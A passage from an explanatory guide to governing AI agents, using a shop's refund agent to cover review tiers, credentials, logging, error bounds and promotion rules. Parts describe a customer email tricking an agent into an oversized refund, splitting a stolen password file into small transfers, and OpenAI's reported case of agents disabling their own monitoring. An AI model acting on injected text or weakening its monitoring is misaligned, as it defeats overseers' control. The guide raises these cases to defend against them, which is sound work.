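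*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the idea to AI in general. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses and risks for assessors to evaluate them all, but they can evaluate the model for a stated use. Similarly, aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf's template covers the application, the people involved, and protected characteristics such as age, disability and language. A shop using the template would have to consider whether its agent misreads complaints from customers who write in a second language.

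For the refund agent, the operating limits could fit on one page:

- **Permitted inputs:** complaints in English about orders from the last 90 days, sent from the customer's own account.
- **Permitted actions:** looking up the order, drafting a reply, and refunding up to $50 to the original card.
- **Excluded cases:** gift cards, suspected fraud, injuries and threats of legal action.
- **Conditions that force a handover:** the customer asks for a person, the photo contradicts the complaint, the order system is down, or two attempts have failed to settle the case.

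The limit of two attempts is important. Arora and colleagues say that somebody has to decide whether an agent should keep trying, and they regard failing to make that decision as a common source of runaway behaviour. Their hospital agent has to stop if chart data are still missing after two hours.

Employees also need time to handle the cases the agent hands over. If it hands over 8% of 1,000 weekly requests and each takes an employee six minutes, the shop needs eight hours of staff time a week. Without those hours, the cases pile up, and the manager will be tempted to loosen the conditions.

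Limits are harder to define for complaints than for roads. A car has sensors for rain and darkness, while an agent has to infer from a customer's wording that someone was hurt. Even for cars, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can list every situation in advance. The safe default is therefore for the shop to send any case outside the permitted inputs to a person, even if no exclusion mentions it. Then, if the manager forgot a situation, an employee spends a few minutes on it and the customer doesn't lose an order.

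Limits can also vary with conditions. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a hospital robot may enter a poorly lit corridor if it stays below a set speed. The hospital may also bar it from a crowded corridor at certain hours, even though it can get through. The shop could lower its $50 cap during the holiday sales, when its employees have less time to notice a problem.

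### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Each permitted action needs its own level of review. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sets that level by how much harm a mistaken action could do and how hard it would be to undo. Low-stakes, reversible actions only need to be logged. For medium-stakes actions, the agent acts and notifies a person, who can revoke the action. High-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions need approval first. Catastrophic or irreversible actions are prohibited unless several people authorise them.

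To find the actions in the first place, a team can use the five classes in a guide by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, summarised for the training organisation SANS: read, write, send, spend and delete. For the refund agent, the sorting might come out like this:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Review at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Exposes a stranger's data if the agent opens the wrong account | No, once someone has seen the data | Log only |
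| Send a reply | A confused or annoyed customer | No, but it can send a correction | Before action |
| Refund up to $50 | At most $50 | Rarely | Before action |
| Refund more than $50 | Possibly hundreds of dollars | Rarely | Agent recommends; employee pays |
| Cancel an order | Customer may lose the last item in stock | Only until someone else buys it | Agent recommends; employee cancels |
| Change its own limits or logs | Every other control may fail | Perhaps not | Forbidden |

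Small refunds are the hardest to assign to a tier. Bahidika's illustrative defaults put refunds in the approval tier, but one of the paper's scenarios describes a mistaken small refund as modest and reversible. These refunds are still the best candidate for less review later because the cap keeps each loss small.

A team can sometimes change an action so that it needs less review. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. A person should approve each removal if the agent deletes messages outright, but the agent can handle routine removals alone if it moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. The shop could do something similar by reserving the items from a cancelled order for 24 hours and emailing the customer. With 50 cancellations a week, the items from each of those 50 orders would be off sale for a day.

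Sorting actions one at a time misses harm that builds up. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords once and then sends it out in 25 small pieces, none of which would trigger an approval. In the shop, a customer with a $150 order could complain three times and collect three $50 refunds, which a limit on total refunds per order would prevent.

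The shop also needs a budget for the agent as a whole. If the agent granted all 1,000 requests at an average of $30, it would pay out $30,000 a week, or about $4,300 a day. A daily budget of $6,000 leaves room for a busy day and limits the damage from a fault that refunds everybody. The $50 cap doesn't limit the total, because 10,000 refunds of $50 in one night would all be within the cap and would cost $500,000.

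Bahidika applied the tiers to 177 incidents from a public database of AI failures, and 41 of them fell in the forbidden tier. This is weaker support than it sounds because the method assigned the tier partly by the harm that followed, which a team sorting actions beforehand doesn't know. The finding that 15 of those 41 involved low autonomy may be more useful. In the paper, low autonomy means that a person approved each consequential action, so approval evidently did not prevent the harm in those cases.

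### Enforcing limits through access rights

The shop could write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's prompt, and the agent would usually comply. But a prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others, and the text of customers' emails can also influence the model's output. An email claiming that a manager has already approved $400 might be enough to produce a $400 refund. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as an outsider tricking an agent that holds valid credentials into misusing them. If the payment system rejects every refund above $50 from the agent's account, the $400 refund fails whatever the model produces.

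An agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems, should be narrow. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, recommend granting particular operations, such as read-only access to certain rows of a database, rather than access to a whole tool. For high-stakes work, they recommend credentials that last only as long as the task. An agent that hands part of its job to another agent should pass on only the access that part needs. The refund agent's key would let it issue small refunds and read the orders of the customer whose case is open. The key would not allow cancellations, so the agent could not cancel an order even if it misread an email.

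For the same reason, the payment system should hold the $50 cap, the limit per order and the daily budget, and the agent should be unable to edit them.

The shop should also keep its test system separate from the live one, with invented customers and different keys. A developer can then let the agent try anything in the test system, and if the agent confuses the two, its key won't work. This precaution is worth the trouble because an agent has already deleted one company's database.

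With narrow access, the agent will sometimes fail at a legitimate task because it lacks a permission, and the quickest fix is to give it broader access. Tomašev and colleagues accept standing permissions for routine, reversible work and reserve the strict version for high-stakes work, which seems about right. If the refund agent needed a fresh credential to look up every order, somebody would soon bypass the rule.

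Access rights can't enforce every limit. A payment system can check an amount, but it can't tell whether a customer is describing an injury. At Doctronic, fixed code can likewise check a drug against a list, but recognising a possible complication depends on how the software interprets the patient's answers. The shop should mark which limits depend on the agent's judgement and test those before launch. It could write 50 complaints that mention an injury, some only in passing, and count how many the agent hands over. If the agent misses three, the manager can add a cruder check, such as sending every message containing "cut", "burn" or "hospital" to an employee.

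### A register of permissions

By this point the shop has made a few dozen decisions, stored across a payment system, a database and a prompt. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes recording such decisions in one table with a row for each workflow. Without such a table, a team has to reconstruct what its AI may do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up. Many teams seem to be in that position. In a SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations reported using generative AI for security work informally with no policy, and 41% reported using it under a strict policy.

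Each row records the level of autonomy for each kind of action, the person who answers for the agent, and the point at which someone can approve or reverse its work. It also records the harm that remains possible, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. Zeltser's levels run from manual, where a person does everything, through advisory, supervised and conditional to independent. The largest jump is from supervised to conditional, because the agent then starts to act without a person approving each action. At launch, the shop's register might have two rows:

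| Workflow | Level | Responsible person | Where a person steps in | Remaining risk | Reopens or expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Looking up orders: independent. Replies and refunds up to $50: supervised. Larger refunds: advisory | Head of customer service | Employee approves each draft and pays larger refunds | About four bad refunds a week get past the employee, costing $120 | New model or prompt; 30 bad refunds found in a month; 31 March 2027 |
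| Cancellations | Advisory | Head of order fulfilment | Employee makes every cancellation | Employee follows bad advice | New model or prompt; any request to let the agent cancel; 31 March 2027 |

Switching the agent to a new model reopens the decision to grant it permission, because it earned that permission under the old model. The record should name one responsible person with the authority to switch the agent off. If the record names a committee, each member can reasonably assume that another is watching.

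A forgotten permission ordinarily continues, but an expiry date makes it end. Anyone who reads the register's old rows in order can also see how far the refund cap has gradually risen.

An expiry date in a spreadsheet does not stop the agent by itself, and Zeltser insists that each row must be enforced through tool settings or a manual check. The shop could set the agent's key to expire on the same day as the row. The manager would then have to renew the permission or return the work to employees. The manager might renew it in a hurry to keep refunds moving, so a reminder a month earlier would help.

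Zeltser limits the register to workflows where mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, including those in which a person still approves each action, and suggests starting with two or three rows.

### What the log should contain

The register records what the agent may do, and the log records what it did. Every later decision about the agent draws on the log, and the shop can't go back and collect a field that it left out. Eight fields cover most of what it will need:

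| Field | Example | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complaint, the photo and the order record as they stood | Did the agent have the right information? |
| Output | The drafted reply and the reason given | Did it misread the complaint? |
| Action | $32 refunded to the customer's card | What might the shop have to undo? |
| Model and prompt version | Exact version numbers | Did errors rise after an update? |
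| Permission relied on | Refunds row, third version | Did the agent break a limit, or was the limit too loose? |
| Reviewer's decision | Approved, changed or rejected, with a name and reason | How often do people agree with the agent, and does one reviewer approve everything? |
| Time | When the request arrived and when the agent and the reviewer each decided | In what order did things happen, and how long did the reviewer take? |
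| Later outcome | Second complaint, card dispute or returned item | Was the decision right? |

Records need separate fields for an agent's output and its actions because the two can differ. An agent may tell a customer that the refund is on its way when the payment has failed.

The version field is easy to overlook, and it can't be reconstructed later. If wrong refunds rise from 20 per 1,000 in March to 35 in April, the shop needs to know whether it switched to a new model on 9 April or customers began to complain about a new product. The European Commission's regulation requires driverless cars to log the software version present at each recorded event, along with the reason where appropriate, the position, and the time to within a second.

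Bahidika would also record the model's stated reasoning, which can help an investigator work out what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal state, so the shop should treat it as a clue and check it against the input.

Teams probably leave the later outcome blank more often than any other field, since it arrives weeks afterwards and from a different system. It is also the only field that can reveal cases where the agent and the reviewer agreed and were both wrong, as with the patient who forgets to mention a kidney problem. The shop can make the outcome easy to collect by giving each complaint a case number that the payment and returns systems also store.

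Storing records of this kind of work costs little. If each case takes 20 kilobytes of text, 1,000 cases a week come to about one gigabyte a year. Adding a three-megabyte photo to every complaint raises the total to roughly 157 gigabytes. An agent that works for hours and opens thousands of files produces far more data, and its owner may have to limit full records to consequential actions.

The larger drawback is the risk to privacy. Complaints contain home addresses and sometimes details of an illness, and the log gathers them in one place where more employees, and perhaps an intruder, can read them. One remedy is to remove identifying details, as the rules for driverless cars require. When investigators retrieve the driving system's records from a car's crash recorder, the data must leave out the date, the time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and give times only as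 seconds before the crash. Arora and colleagues forbid their hospital agent to retain information that identifies a patient after the episode of care, unless someone authorises it. That rule covers the agent's memory, but the hospital still keeps an audit log of every access to patient data.

The shop could follow the same division. It might clear the agent's memory when a case closes, keep the full log for six months to cover most card disputes, and then remove names and free text and keep the rest for two years. For some systems the law sets a minimum retention period. Deleting the text also means the shop can no longer run old complaints through a new model to see whether it does better. Keeping a few hundred complaints with the personal details replaced would preserve most of that benefit.

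### Keeping logs and monitoring out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit its own log, a good record in that log is very weak evidence that it behaved well. An agent can weaken oversight without bad intentions. One told to free disk space might delete old logs, and one told to reduce false alarms might switch off the alarm. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring around them. ABC News covered the episode in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

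The most reliable arrangement is for a separate program to write the log. The agent sends its refund request to this program, which checks the limits, records the request, and only then forwards it to the payment system. The agent has no key to the payment system or the log's storage. If the log is full or broken, no refunds go out, which is inconvenient but forces someone to fix the log.

The log should accept new entries and refuse changes to old ones. Bahidika and the European rules both call for protection against tampering. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an entry, the codes from that point on no longer match unless they are all recalculated. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so the shop should copy the latest code to another system each day.

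The same separation should cover the alarm settings, the share of cases that people review, and the selection of those cases. An agent that selected its own cases for review could make its work look better than it is. Coding agents need particular care because they may be able to edit the monitoring software. A person should approve every change to that software, even if the agent is allowed to change the rest of the code by itself.

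Each week, the manager can check the log against the payment provider's statement, which depends on neither the agent nor the log. If the log shows 962 refunds and the statement shows 965, three payments went out by a route that nobody was recording, and the manager should find that route before giving the agent more work.

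## Measuring success on the first task

With a complete log, the shop can work out how well its refund agent is doing, but the answer depends heavily on which errors it counts. The agent makes 20 errors per 1,000 requests, and the employee catches 16 of them. Counting only the four bad refunds that reach customers gives an error rate of 0.4%, while counting only the employee's corrections gives 1.6%. The true rate is 2%, which nobody at the shop can see directly.

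The 0.4% figure measures how the agent and the employee perform together, but a decision to reduce review depends on how the agent performs alone. The figure is therefore the least useful one for that decision, even though it is the most tempting to use.

### What to count

The shop can draw four measures from its log:

| Measure | Example result for 1,000 decisions | What the shop would miss |
|---|---|---|
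| Agreement rate | Employee would have decided the same way in 984 | Four cases in which both were wrong |
| Corrections | 16 changed decisions and 45 reworded replies | Errors the employee overlooked |
| Later outcomes | Six second complaints and two card disputes within 60 days | Customers who got too much and kept quiet |
| Severe errors | None | Severe errors too rare to turn up in 1,000 cases |

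The agreement rate is available the same day at no extra cost, so it tends to become the main figure reported. Corrections add detail if the employee gives a reason, since rewording an apology matters much less than changing $45 to $15. Later outcomes come closest to the truth, but they are biased because a customer who deserved $30 and got nothing will probably complain, while one who got $30 by mistake probably won't. Utah has a similar gap, because Doctronic can report only the harm it learns of to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and a patient who is hospitalized may never contact the company.

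Severe errors need to be counted separately. Handling 50 broken-mug cases well doesn't make up for sending one customer's home address to another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. Their example log has 50,000 decisions and four failures, two of each kind. Someone who knew only the total would have to guess how many failures were the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad found that even people who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

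Counting results separately also allows a different rule for each. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accepts a change to an agent only if it improves at least one main measure and makes no protected measure worse by more than a small margin. If payments to the wrong account were a protected measure under such a rule, more polite replies could not make up for an increase beyond that margin.

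### How often reviewers agree with each other

An agent and an employee can agree and both be wrong, or disagree without either being wrong. If one employee refunds a scratched mug in full and another offers half, an agent that always matches the first will disagree with the second. The agent's agreement rate therefore means little until the shop knows how often its employees agree with one another.

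An AI grader's rate of agreement with human experts can be misleading unless it is compared with how often the experts agree with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, the AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a similar test, the figures were 96.2% and 99.8%. The GDPval grader therefore disagreed with an expert about 1.2 times as often as another expert would have, and the MKA grader about 19 times as often. MKA's grader is still accurate in absolute terms, and MKA's grading criteria were evidently much clearer.

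*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formal test. At least three people judge each item. A program takes three of their answers, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. It repeats this over many random samples. The AI passes if, at 95% confidence, the swap increases disagreement by no more than a tenth over the level among the people alone. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to judge every item, which few businesses could arrange.

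With default prompting, the AI passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

About 100 items were often enough. For the shop, three employees each deciding the same 100 requests, at two minutes per request, would take ten hours of work in total. They should decide without seeing the agent's draft or each other's answers, because seeing the draft would probably bias them towards it.

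The test has two weaknesses. First, if people barely agree with each other, even an AI that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues measure agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and they advise against using the test when agreement between people is below 0.2. Correcting for chance matters because, if 95% of requests deserve a refund, an agent that refunds everybody will agree with a careful employee 95% of the time. Second, comparing an AI with people cannot expose a mistake that the people share.

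Without a published figure for agreement between Utah's reviewing physicians, Doctronic's 91% is hard to judge.

### Error bounds from a clean record

Severe errors are rare, so the shop may see none for months. It then has to decide how much that proves.

If the agent makes a severe error in 1% of cases, its chance of getting through 250 cases without one is 0.99^250, or 8%. At an error rate of 1.2%, the chance falls to 5%. Statisticians conventionally call 1.2% the 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce a record this clean less than one time in 20. For more than about 30 cases with no severe errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound.

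| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row matters because "ten clean approvals" is a common rule for letting an agent act alone. Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise the rule on these grounds in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. The 25.9% means that ten cases are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails, and they warn against reading it as the chance that the next action fails.

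To reach the last row, the shop would need 30 weeks of full review without a severe error. Even then, a rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean about five severe errors a year, because the shop handles 52,000 requests annually. The risk rises quickly at looser bounds. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions.

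The same arithmetic applies to Utah's 250 prescriptions per medication group. If Doctronic's system made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250. Checking 250 cases is therefore a reasonable way to find common errors, but it would often miss rare, deadly ones.

The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before interpreting a count of zero. If the shop's employee catches 80% of errors, the bound after a clean run of 250 is 1.5% instead of 1.2%. If the employee would catch only half of severe errors, the bound on those is 2.4%.

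Zero severe errors isn't always a realistic target. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller, because finding no liver problems would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The plan included a comparison group because a few liver problems were expected in such patients even without the drug. The shop could likewise compare the agent's severe errors with those its employees made before it started using the agent.

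Finally, the cases have to be separate pieces of evidence. If 60 of the 250 complaints concern the same faulty kettle, the shop has tested the agent on closer to 190 situations.

### Passing a bar by luck

Most promotion thresholds allow a few errors, and a system can then pass by luck. The Utah Department of Commerce's 98% bar for Legion Health, for example, allows four disagreements in 250 requests. If each request carries the same independent chance of a disagreement, the chance of passing is as follows:

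| True agreement rate | Chance of four or fewer disagreements in 250 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.5% | 99% |

A system with a true rate of 97% would average 7.5 disagreements in 250 requests, but about one time in eight it would have four or fewer and pass. A 99% system would fail about one time in nine. The test distinguishes 95% from 99% fairly well, but 97% from 98% poorly.

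The first row also shows why the bar should take human agreement into account. If colleagues agreed with 95% of a physician's renewals, that physician would pass Legion's test about once in 200 attempts. A bar of 98% makes sense only where physicians nearly always agree with one another.

The state could reduce lucky passes by applying the bar to the lower end of the plausible range instead of the observed average, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* does. For Legion, the state would have to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 98%, which would allow one disagreement in 250 cases instead of four. A 97% system would then pass only about 0.4% of the time, but a 99% system would pass only 29% of the time. Reviewing 1,000 cases would help, because the same rule would allow 12 disagreements and a 99% system would pass 79% of the time.

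Legion's second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, helps catch systems that passed the first stage by luck. A system with 97% agreement would average 30 disagreements and have practically no chance of passing. But physicians review these prescriptions after they have gone out, so some patients would already have the wrong renewals. Such a system would reach its tenth disagreement, which makes a pass impossible, after about 330 requests on average, and the state would do well to stop there instead of waiting for all 1,000.

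### Repeated attempts

Those chances apply to a single attempt. If a company can try again with 250 new requests after each failure, a 97% system has a 34% chance of passing within three attempts and about 50% within five. A manager who checks the latest 250 refunds every Friday, and promotes the agent the first time its success rate is high enough, is also making repeated attempts, even without intending to cheat.

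*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) measures how often its own promotion rule keeps useless changes. The rule keeps a change to the software around a robot's AI model if the new version passes at least three more test episodes than the old one and has no more unsafe episodes. A change with no real effect is kept about 28% of the time, so someone who tried three such changes would have a 63% chance of keeping at least one. The cause is random variation between runs. In three identical runs, the system passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs.

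The researchers chose this loose rule deliberately and used it only to decide which changes to keep. They based their conclusions on separate tasks, which they ran three times. The shop could do the same by setting aside a few hundred old complaints that nobody uses to tune the agent.

A simple correction is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder. If the shop allows five attempts and designs each so that a bad agent has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that a bad agent passes at least one is at most 5%.

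A sequential test lets the shop check the results after every case. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts to detect when an AI agent has got worse. The tester first picks a success rate that is good enough and one that is too low. After each case, the tester compares how well the two rates explain the results so far, and stops when the difference is large enough.

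Suppose the shop picks 99% and 97% and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test then reduces to a score in which the agent gains one point for each agreement and loses 54 for each disagreement. It passes at +145 points and fails at −145. An agent with no disagreements passes after 145 cases, and each disagreement means it needs another 54 agreements. Three disagreements in the first 20 cases make it fail. An agent that agrees 97% of the time has only about a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the manager checks the score.

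On average, a 99% agent would need roughly 300 cases and a 97% agent between 200 and 250. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need more than 500. These error rates no longer hold if the manager restarts the test after a failure without changing the agent, or adjusts the pass mark when the score is close.

### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

In June 2026 Weber and Taneja published a full promotion rule for individual skills. It divides an agent's work into windows, each with a fixed number of consecutive outputs, and sets four conditions for moving up a level:

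1. People corrected a smaller share of outputs in the latest window than in the window three earlier.
2. The latest share is at or below a set limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs in the latest window reach an acceptable score.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system automatically demotes a skill if the correction rate rises above a second limit or if the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. To move back up, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

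Weber and Taneja leave the limits to the user. Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 refunds, allows four corrections, requires 95 acceptable scores, and demotes the agent above eight corrections:

| Window | Corrections | Outputs with an acceptable score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 88 |
| 2 | 6 | 93 |
| 3 | 7 | 92 |
| 4 | 3 | 96 |

After the fourth window, the agent's three corrections are fewer than nine and within the limit of four, and its 96 scores exceed the threshold of 95. It now needs only the manager's authorisation. If a later window had ten corrections, the agent would return to closer review at once.

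The rule is well structured, particularly in combining slow promotion with fast demotion. But 100 outputs is a small sample. Three corrections in 100 are compatible with a true correction rate as high as 7.6%. An agent whose true rate stays at 5%, which is above the limit, would meet the first two conditions in about 31% of checks, and it gets another check with every new window.

The first condition also has a flaw. An agent that never needs a correction can't meet it, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. The agent in the table can move up, but a perfect agent would qualify only after making a mistake, for instance with one correction in window five and none in window eight. Requiring the rate to be "no higher" than before would fix this and still keep out an agent that is getting worse.

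The correction rate is also unreliable for deciding when to demote the agent. Once the agent reaches the top level, people step in only for exceptions, so they make fewer corrections whether or not it is doing well. The shop would have to keep checking a sample of refunds for the rate to mean anything. Before promotion, careless reviewers can also make too few corrections, so Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring them.

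Their later paper proposes a rule that does reward a perfect record. The organisation picks the failure rate it can tolerate, and the agent needs enough consecutive clean approvals to exclude anything higher. That means 59 for a tolerance of 5%, or 149 for 2%. One rejection resets the count to zero. Taneja and Weber report that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to achieve a run of 59. One that fails 1% of the time would need only about 81.

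But the reset gives a bad agent unlimited attempts. An agent that fails 10% of the time would still get 59 successes in a row after about 5,000 approvals on average, which would take the refund agent five weeks. Applying the rule to many permissions also leads to wrong promotions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who applies it to 100 separate permissions should expect about five. A cap on the number of attempts would help with repeated tries, and a stricter standard for each permission would help when there are many permissions.

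### Scores from an AI judge

Scoring every output by hand would take as long as reviewing it, so the quality score in the third condition will often come from another AI system. In a small experiment, Weber and Taneja had one language model write professional advice and another score it from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether it gave a clear next step and stayed within safe limits. They used 40 to 60 prompts in each part.

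The system averaged 0.717 with only the source documents. Its average rose to 0.957 after those documents were turned into structured guidance on the expert's method and style, then fell to 0.930 when the topics of the requests were changed.

The drop in the average is small, but two of the six qualities scored well below the others. Practical next steps scored 0.770 and safe limits scored 0.870, so the other four must have averaged about 0.985. A shop that tracked only the average might have missed this. When the system switched to a method that combines several draft answers, the score for next steps rose to 0.905 and the average returned to 0.957.

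Weber and Taneja present the experiment as an illustration, which is fair. They used one collection of documents and reported no confidence intervals, significance tests, or measure of how often different judges agreed. The scores are also for advice that no person had yet checked. The published results include no correction rates or promotions, so they don't test the promotion rule.

An AI judge's scores can also be consistently too high or too low. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are good. A lenient judge passes 99% of the good ones and half of the bad ones, 941 in all, so the measured success rate is 94.1% when the true rate is 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of outputs to estimate those two pass rates, and then correcting the score. Here, subtracting the 50% pass rate for bad outputs from 94.1% and dividing by the 49-point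 gap between the two pass rates gives 90%.

The correction is only as good as the labelled sample. The judge may also be more lenient towards one system than another, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in a close comparison even a modest leftover bias can make the worse system look better. The gap between 0.957 and 0.930 is small enough to make this a concern.

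### From past safety to future safety

Error bounds use only the agent's record, but people usually know other things about the agent too, such as how carefully its developers tested it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to combine the prior confidence this knowledge gives them with a record of safe operation.

Human drivers in the US cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Showing from its driving record alone that a driverless car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues, who wrote with driverless cars in mind, ask only how likely the car is to get through the next stretch without an accident. If the answer is good enough, the company can operate for that stretch, collect more evidence, and ask again. Aviation already had a similar argument, described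 in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). A new aircraft needs enough evidence only for its first six months in a small fleet, and the evidence from those months then supports the next six in a larger fleet.

For the shop, the event to avoid might be a catastrophic failure, such as refunding every customer in the database. Suppose the manager is 82% sure that the agent has no fault that could cause this, which leaves an 18% chance that it does. The agent has handled 10,000 cases without such a failure. A fault that caused failures often would almost certainly have shown up already, and one that caused them extremely rarely probably wouldn't do so in the next 10,000 cases either. The worst possibility is a fault between these extremes, with about a 48% chance of staying hidden for 10,000 cases.

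For that fault, the chance that it exists, has stayed hidden so far and strikes in the next 10,000 cases is 18% × 48% × 52%, or about 4.5%. The shop already knows that the first 10,000 cases went well, which had about a 91% chance of happening. Dividing 4.5% by 91% gives 5%. So the manager can be 95% confident about the next 10,000 cases, whatever the fault's true rate. Other levels of prior confidence give shorter or longer periods:

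| Prior confidence that no such fault exists | Future cases with 95% confidence, after 10,000 safe ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 82% | 10,000 |
| 88% | 20,000 |
| 92% | 50,000 |

The period is measured in cases rather than months. At 1,000 requests a week, 10,000 cases take ten weeks, but if the shop expands to 5,000 requests a week, they take only two weeks.

Nearly everything depends on the prior confidence, which people tend to overrate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example in which experts are 99% sure that a system's chance of an accident is at most one in a billion. If they are wrong, the chance could be one in 1,000. The overall risk could then be as high as one in 100,000, almost all of it from the 1% doubt. Reducing that doubt would therefore lower the risk far more than proving a rate below one in a billion.

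It's hard to see how a manager could justify being 82% sure that a language model has no catastrophic fault. Bishop and colleagues find such confidence more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting. The shop's equivalent of that monitor is the daily budget in its payment system, a few lines of code that someone can check completely.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, that failures in different cases are independent, and that past cases resemble future ones. Summer driving, for example, is poor evidence about winter roads. Old evidence can still count in part, but its contribution is limited. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that has completed 200 safe scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from a harder, older setting raises confidence from 84% to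 about 90%, and more scenarios from the older setting add very little.

Under this method, even one accident would destroy all confidence in future operation. The method therefore suits failures that should never happen, but is no use for ordinary wrong refunds, which happen 20 times a week.

The assumption that conditions stay the same is the hardest to meet when deciding whether to reduce review, because an employee checked every case while the shop built up its record. If the employee stopped three catastrophic payments in those 10,000 cases, the agent failed three times even though the shop had no catastrophes. Taneja and Weber write that they know of no way to work out from approval records alone how often an agent would fail without review. The shop can get closer to this rate because its log keeps the agent's original drafts and the later outcomes. It should count every serious error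 in a draft as a failure, including those the employee stopped. It will still miss any errors that the employee approved and no customer reported.

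## Judging whether success carries over to an adjacent task

The shop's manager now has a fair idea of how often the refund agent makes mistakes, and would like it to cancel orders too. The agent has never cancelled an order, so the manager has to judge from its record on refunds. The usual argument is that the agent handled refunds well and cancellations are similar, so it should be allowed to handle those too.

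### What the argument assumes

The first step has to be true of the agent alone, without the employee who catches 16 of its 20 errors.

The second step, that cancellations are like refunds, holds only if the two tasks are alike in what made the agent succeed and what could make it fail. The agent may have done well on refunds because most customers attach a photo of the broken mug, which they don't do when cancelling an order. The similarity people notice, that both tasks begin with an email about an order, doesn't rule out this difference.

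The conclusion is ambiguous because "may" can refer to ability or permission. If the first two steps hold, the agent is probably able to cancel orders. Whether the shop should let it do so also depends on how much harm a wrong cancellation would do, which the refund record doesn't show. A manager could be 90% sure that the agent would cancel orders well and still want an employee to approve each cancellation.

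Success with refunds is still a good reason to try the agent on cancellations before trying it on, for example, supplier negotiations, but it is a much weaker reason to start cancellations with less review than refunds had at the start.

### Six points of comparison

To judge how alike two tasks are, the manager can compare their inputs, the knowledge they require, the actions they involve, the people they affect, the worst harm they could do, and how soon an error would show. The table compares two of the tasks in Utah's pilots, renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets and diagnosing mild acne. Some details of the acne service come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

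| | Renewing a blood pressure tablet | Diagnosing and treating mild acne |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photo of the pill bottle, pharmacy record, patient's answers | Five-angle face scan, questionnaire |
| Knowledge required | Whether an existing treatment still suits the patient | Whether it is acne, how severe it is, and which cream to use |
| Actions | Continue the same drug at the same dose | Start a new drug |
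| People affected | Patients who already take the drug, many of them older | Adults who may never have used it |
| Worst harm | Kidney damage or a dangerous fall in blood pressure | A cream used in pregnancy, or a more serious skin disease missed |
| How soon an error shows | Perhaps not for months, without a blood test | Irritation within days; a missed disease much later |

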